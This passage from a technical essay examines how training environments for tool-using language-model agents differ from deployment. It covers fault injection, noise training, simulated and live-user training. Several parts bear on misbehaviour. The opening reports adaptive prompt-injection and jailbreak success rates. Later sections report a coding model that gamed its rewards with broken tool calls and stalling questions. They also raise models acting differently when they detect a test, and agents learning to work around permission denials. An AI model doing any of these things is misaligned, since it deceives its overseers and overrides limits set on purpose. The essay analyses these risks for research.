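The environment term is also no longer fixed. The attacker chooses what page to write based on how the agent behaves, so E′ depends on π, as it did when an agent received messages from copies of itself. Unlike those copies, the attacker is trying to make the agent fail. If developers train a new version to resist the known attacks, the attacker can test that version and switch to replies it handles badly. A measurement of the old environment is then of little use for predicting the new one, even though the websites and file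 systems work as before.

Repeated attempts have a large effect even without any cleverness. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If the agent becomes ten times as resistant, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps if attempts are slow, expensive or easy to detect, but much less if the attacker can rehearse in private on the same model. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts than this estimate.

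A harness can change how well a model resists this kind of pressure. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* includes a test in which an automated attacker keeps revising a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 on its own and 60% of the time in each of two chemistry harnesses. The model's recorded refusal rate fell from 80% to 6% in one harness and 8% in the other. The attacks came through the user's request, not a tool reply, so the results don't measure how often planted instructions would succeed, but they show that resistance measured on a bare model may not hold for an agent built on it.

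Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, also generally describe models that resist most single planted instructions but give in more often when an attacker can adapt and try again. Figures from different cards are hard to compare because they depend on the number of attempts, the agent's tools and whether separate filters check the text before the model reads it.

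An agent could in principle resist attacks worded in ways it never saw in training by treating text from tools as information and never as orders. But users often want agents to follow instructions in files, for example when a coding agent has to follow a project's contribution guide or carry out the steps in a ticket. The agent then has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's request, and an instruction planted by an attacker can look exactly like one a colleague wrote. If nothing in the history distinguishes the two, the agent will treat them the same way, just as it would treat identical replies from a test system and a live one the same way.

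## Widening the observations met in training

Developers can shrink the environment term by changing the replies an agent gets during training. They can make tools fail, use more varied environments, let a language model write the replies, or train on the work of real users. In one test, agents trained with noisy tools and users lost about a seventh of their score when a benchmark added noise, while agents trained without noise lost nearly a quarter. But the benchmark used the same kinds of noise as the training.

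Suppose a fraction λ of training replies comes from a new source F and the rest from the old environment E. The divergence of the deployed environment E′ from this mixture then has two upper limits:

KL(E′ ‖ mixture) ≤ KL(E′ ‖ F) + ln(1/λ)

KL(E′ ‖ mixture) ≤ KL(E′ ‖ E) + ln(1/(1 − λ))

With λ = 0.05, the added terms are 3.0 and 0.05 nats. If F resembles deployment, even this small share of it is enough to reduce an infinite divergence to a modest one. If E already resembled deployment, adding F raises the divergence by at most 0.05 nats. Neither limit helps with a reply that has zero probability under both E and F, and so lies outside the support of training.

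| Method | What it does to the training environment | Effect on the environment term |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | Replaces some replies with an error message | Smaller if deployed tools fail in the same way |
| Noise training | Has a language model spoil some replies | Smaller for the kinds of noise it writes |
| Varied environments | Replaces one environment with many | Smaller if deployment resembles one of them |
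| Simulated replies | Replaces the tool with an imitation | Depends on the imitation |
| Live use | Replaces E with E′ | Close to zero |
| Predicting observations | Leaves the replies as they are | None |

### Injected faults

The simplest way to widen the observations met in training is to add a single error message. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent looks up flights, hotels and other details with six search tools, then writes an itinerary that fits a budget and other constraints. In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, each tool call during training had some chance of returning a message that the tool was not available. The researchers varied this chance from 0% to 10% between training runs, then tested the resulting agents with tools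 that never failed.

Tool failure rates of up to 5% hardly changed the agents' success. At 10%, training became slower and more erratic, and success clearly fell. Wu and colleagues explain that when tools fail often, an agent completes too few tasks to get a useful reward. The demonstrations used before reinforcement learning averaged about nine tool calls. Nine calls in a row all work 63% of the time if 5% of calls fail, but only 39% of the time if 10% fail.

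The test had no faults, so it shows whether fault injection does harm but not how much it helps. In the earlier two-tool example, tools failed in 1% of calls in training and 20% in deployment, which gave an environment term of 0.429 nats per step. Injecting failures into 5% of training calls would cut this to 0.113 nats, and 10% would cut it to 0.035. Most of the reduction comes at a rate that did no harm in TravelPlanner. However, the calculation assumes that deployed tools fail with the same message as the injected failures, or that the agent treats other failure messages the same way.

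An agent also learns from injected faults how to respond when a call fails. In TravelPlanner each call had a random chance of failing, so an agent that repeated a failed search would usually succeed, even though the error message implied that the tool was down. Repeating a search did no harm, but if a deployed payment tool timed out after the money had gone through, an agent that had learned to repeat failed calls would pay twice.

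### Noise written by a language model

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of faults. During training, a 72-billion-parameter language model turns some tool outputs into errors, cuts others short, or adds wrong information or needless detail. It also makes some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded, without changing the task's goal.

The agent makes 64 attempts at each task, all clean at first. Once the agent's success rate with a kind of noise comes within 5 points of its clean rate, the system makes that noise more severe and applies it to more attempts, up to half of the total. It compares noisy and clean attempts only within their own groups.

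If 32 clean attempts succeed 60% of the time and 32 noisy ones 20% of the time, every success in a single combined group scores 1.2 standard deviations above the average. In separate groups, a noisy success scores 2.0 standard deviations above its group's average and a clean one 0.8, so the agent learns more from each success under noise.

The baseline was GSPO, a variant of GRPO, trained without noise. The table gives average success rates in percent over six domains from τ²-bench and VitaBench. The noisy versions come from AgentNoiseBench.

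| Model | Training | Clean test | Noisy test | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

On-policy training without noise raised both the clean and noisy scores but barely changed the proportion of the score lost to noise. Training with noise reduced that proportion by more than a third and also raised clean scores slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise makes tasks harder in a useful way, because the agent has to resolve ambiguities and recover from errors.

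Too much noise in training undid the benefit. On VitaBench's delivery tasks, the smaller model scored 21.3% in the clean test after training without noise and 22.3% after training with noise in some attempts. When every training attempt was noisy, it scored 14.8%, barely above the untrained model's 13.8%. Even in the noisy test, it scored only 13.3%, compared with 16.0% after training without noise.

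With this method, the smaller model also made fewer tool calls in noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 after training without noise, and its responses were about twice as long. The researchers conclude that the model avoids redundant calls.

The four kinds of tool noise used in training match those in AgentNoiseBench, and eight of the paper's twelve authors also worked on that benchmark. The result therefore shows that training on these faults helps agents handle new examples of them. The result also combines user noise with tool noise, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from better handling of tool replies.

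### More varied environments

Developers can also change the whole environment. Xi and colleagues found that training in a second environment did little to improve an agent's performance in others, but training may transfer better from some environments than from others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

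The environments were compared on two properties. Information richness is the average number of characters in each state the agent sees. Planning complexity is the average number of steps per attempt, with a failed attempt counted as 50 steps. The ranks below are for agents that first went through SFT.

| Trained in | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank for scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
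| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two environments that combine rich states with long plans rank highest. Realism seems to matter less, since an abstract puzzle did better than a household simulation. But with only four environments, many other properties could explain the same ranking, and three of the four differ by just two steps in planning complexity. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

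They tested only the first property directly, by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half the training runs. In a household task, for example, the text might mention that a wall is blue. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The next table shows average success rates in the environments where the agent had not trained. The agents without SFT had instead gone through a short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop. Their averages leave out SciWorld, where they almost always failed.

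| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | After training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Without SFT | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Without SFT | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| With SFT | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| With SFT | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| With SFT | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text helped in all six cases, typically recovering about a third of the loss, but no agent did better in other environments than it had before training. Each agent's gain in the environment where it trained changed by at most 4 points.

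Adding a remark about a blue wall to ALFWorld's observations leaves the environment term between ALFWorld and WebShop as large as before, because ALFWorld still does not return web pages. The gain may instead come from the agent getting better at picking out what matters in a long text, which lowers its loss on unfamiliar histories. In another of the paper's examples, a monitor in a household room displays a random WebShop page. If the added text comes from a test environment, some of the gain may come from familiarity with that text.

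Covering an environment directly in the SFT data had a larger effect in some cases. After training in Sokoban, the agent without SFT fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in WebShop, while the agent whose SFT data included WebShop trajectories fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the SFT data did not include Sokoban. After training in WebShop, the agent with SFT fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in Sokoban, while the agent without SFT stayed at about 12.5%.

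#### Thousands of small environments

Du, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, tried variety on a much larger scale, with 13,000 environments made from programming exercises. One exercise is to find the number closest to K in a sorted list. The agent solves it by using tools instead of writing a program. One tool gives K and the length of the list, another looks up single elements, and a third submits the answer. A language model writes the code for the tools. The researchers keep an environment only if at least one of ten programs written by a language model can solve it with those tools.

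After reinforcement learning in these environments, the average score on six outside benchmarks rose by 2.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 7.3 points for a 32-billion one and 4.1 points for a 72-billion one. The smallest model gained 7.7 points in ALFWorld. In Xi and colleagues' study, training a 7-billion-parameter model in a single other environment raised its ALFWorld score by at most 4.9 points. The comparison is rough because the CodeGym test used only 50 ALFWorld problems and the studies used different prompts.

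Much of CodeGym's benefit did not require on-policy training. Du and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter model by SFT on successful trajectories from a stronger model in the same environments. This raised the trained model's average on the outside benchmarks from 42.3% to 47.9%, compared with 49.6% after reinforcement learning. SFT on trajectories from the solution programs lowered the average to 41.3%. The variety of environments may therefore account for most of the gain, if the trajectories come from a capable agent.

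#### One detailed environment

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a single company in detail, a computer parts retailer with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. The records include conflicting timestamps and missing entries, and the search tools cut off long lists of results without notice. In one test, GPT-5.2 set a limit on the number of results when it searched for a product's November orders, got exactly ten, and treated them as the complete list.

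The researchers trained GLM-4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. On 150 held-out tasks, its success rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. These tasks came from the same simulated company, so they do not test unfamiliar tools. The gains on outside benchmarks were smaller:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
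| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

On Toolathlon, the agent solved 19 of 108 tasks in all three attempts, up from 10. Mehta and colleagues credit the diversity of the tasks, the experts' scoring rules and the realistic workflows, but they did not test the effect of removing any of these. They also work for Surge AI, the company that built the environment.

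### Simulated replies

A language model can also replace a tool. Its prompt contains the tool's description and the agent's call, often with hidden facts about the task, and its output becomes the reply. Developers can then train an agent to use a service that would be too expensive or risky to call thousands of times. The noise training described above uses a language model only to rewrite replies the tool has already produced. In CodeGym, a language model writes the tool's code once, and the code then produces every reply.

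These methods differ in how consistent the replies are. If an agent saves a note at turn 3, a real file system returns the same note at turn 20. A language model that simulates a file system has to reproduce the note from the text in its prompt. If it contradicts an earlier reply at 1% of turns, about 55% of 80-turn runs will contain at least one contradiction. An agent trained on such replies might learn to ignore contradictions that would indicate a real fault in deployment.

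In the *ZeroSearch* experiments, agents learned nearly as much from simulated search results as from Google's. The difference between simulated and human customers on τ-bench was clearer. Neither finding covers tools that change files or databases, where consistent simulation matters most.

A simulator's instructions also limit what it produces. If developers tell it to imitate a working service, it may rarely simulate an outage. They can ask for outages, but only if they think of them.

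### Training on live use

Training on real users' sessions removes the need for simulation. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer this way. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version to users. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the company's account to March 2026, this cycle can take as little as five hours.

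During this training, the replies come from users' own files, test runners and networks, so E is the same as E′. The tasks are also the users' own, and frequent updates keep the data almost fully on-policy. All three terms of the decomposition are therefore close to zero during training. Some shift returns if users install new tools or different people start using the agent.

Training on live sessions also makes it harder for the agent to tell training from deployment, because live sessions contain no signs of a fake environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor explains that training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one. A model that can tell might learn to behave well only in the fake environment.

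In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users, Composer 1.5's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often after this training. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company's figures show that the whole process improved the agent, but not how much of the improvement came from more realistic observations.

Realistic replies also do not guarantee good rewards. The programming news site daily.dev reports that the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The model learned these bad habits even though the environment term was close to zero.

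Live use gives an agent little practice with rare tool replies. A fault that occurs in one session in 100,000 is just as rare in the training data, but developers can inject it as often as necessary. Mistakes in live use also affect real users, so developers can't let an agent repeatedly delete the wrong table in a customer's database, as they could in a sandbox.

An agent also normally gets only one attempt at a user's request, so methods such as GRPO have no other attempts to compare it with. Liu and colleagues point out that data from deployed models mostly consists of single attempts and comes from an older policy. Updating the model frequently solves the problem of old data, and a very large number of users can partly make up for having one attempt per request. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe similar training for a model that suggests a programmer's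 next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion is brief, however, whereas an agent's session can take dozens of turns.

Cursor also used a simulated harness to train Composer 2.5 with reinforcement learning, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Learning to predict observations

Most training code masks observations, so the agent learns to respond to them but not to predict them. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add a stage that also trains the agent to predict them. They used Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

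The agent first plays the game and, before each move, writes down the current state and the state it expects next. These descriptions are often wrong, so the researchers replace them with the true states from the simulator. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the agent on the corrected reasoning and actions. The environment's messages remain masked, but the agent learns their content because the corrected reasoning includes it. Finally, the researchers train the agent with ordinary reinforcement learning.

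The researchers also made the observations easier to read. In Sokoban, for example, they added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid of symbols. The table shows success rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 17.2 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 22.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, with clearer observations | 52.7 | 27.6 | 39.1 |
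| Prediction first, then the same | 59.8 | 70.9 | 59.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the clearer observations in Sokoban and from learning to predict in FrozenLake. When Chen and colleagues masked the states in the prediction stage, that stage brought no improvement. When they kept the agent's own mistaken descriptions instead of the true states, the Sokoban score fell to 39.2%, lower than without the prediction stage. Each result comes from a single training run.

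This method requires a simulator that can supply the true state, which a website or a customer's computer usually can't. It also adds no new replies to training. An agent trained this way in Sokoban scored 15.9% in FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. An agent that predicts replies could in principle notice when a tool behaves strangely, but these experiments did not test that.

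### Recovery from unforeseen replies

Injected and simulated replies cover only what a designer chose or a model generated, and live use covers only what has already happened to users. An attacker can look for replies outside both. Supporters of broad training can answer that it need not cover everything, because an agent trained on enough variety might learn a general way to recover by noticing that a reply is odd, checking it and trying something else.

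CodeGym gives this view some support. Its small programming tasks have little in common with customer service or household chores, yet agents trained on them improved at both. Du and colleagues found that the trained agents planned more before acting. Explicit reasoning may be part of what carries over. An agent that Liu and colleagues trained in ALFWorld with reasoning scored 30.5% in WebShop, while one trained and tested without it scored 1.0%.

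But an agent can get better at planning without getting better at recovering from errors. CodeGym's tools return error messages when a call fails, so agents trained in it practised on-policy with errors in thousands of environments. The 7-billion-parameter model still often repeated a failed call with the same arguments. Larger models gained more from the training overall, so recovering from errors in general may require a model that can already work out what went wrong.

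To test directly whether training with faults prepares an agent for new kinds of fault, researchers could leave one kind out of training. For example, they could train an agent with errors, truncated replies and needless detail, then test it with wrong information. If its performance dropped less than that of an agent trained without any faults, it would have learned something more general than how to handle the faults it had practised on. Neither the TravelPlanner study nor the noise-training study ran this test.

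An agent with general recovery skills also can't recover information that a reply leaves out. After a timeout, the agent may need to check whether a payment went through before it tries again. It will learn to check only if some training tools complete an action and then report a failure, and if the reward depends on what actually happened.

The same training could weaken an agent's restraint. Suppose developers inject "permission denied" messages at random and reward the agent whenever it finishes the task. The agent would learn to treat a denial as another fault to work around, but in deployment someone may have set that limit on purpose. The studies of faults and noise measured task success, not whether agents respected such limits. Developers could reduce this risk by including denials that the agent should accept, and rewarding it for stopping and telling the user.
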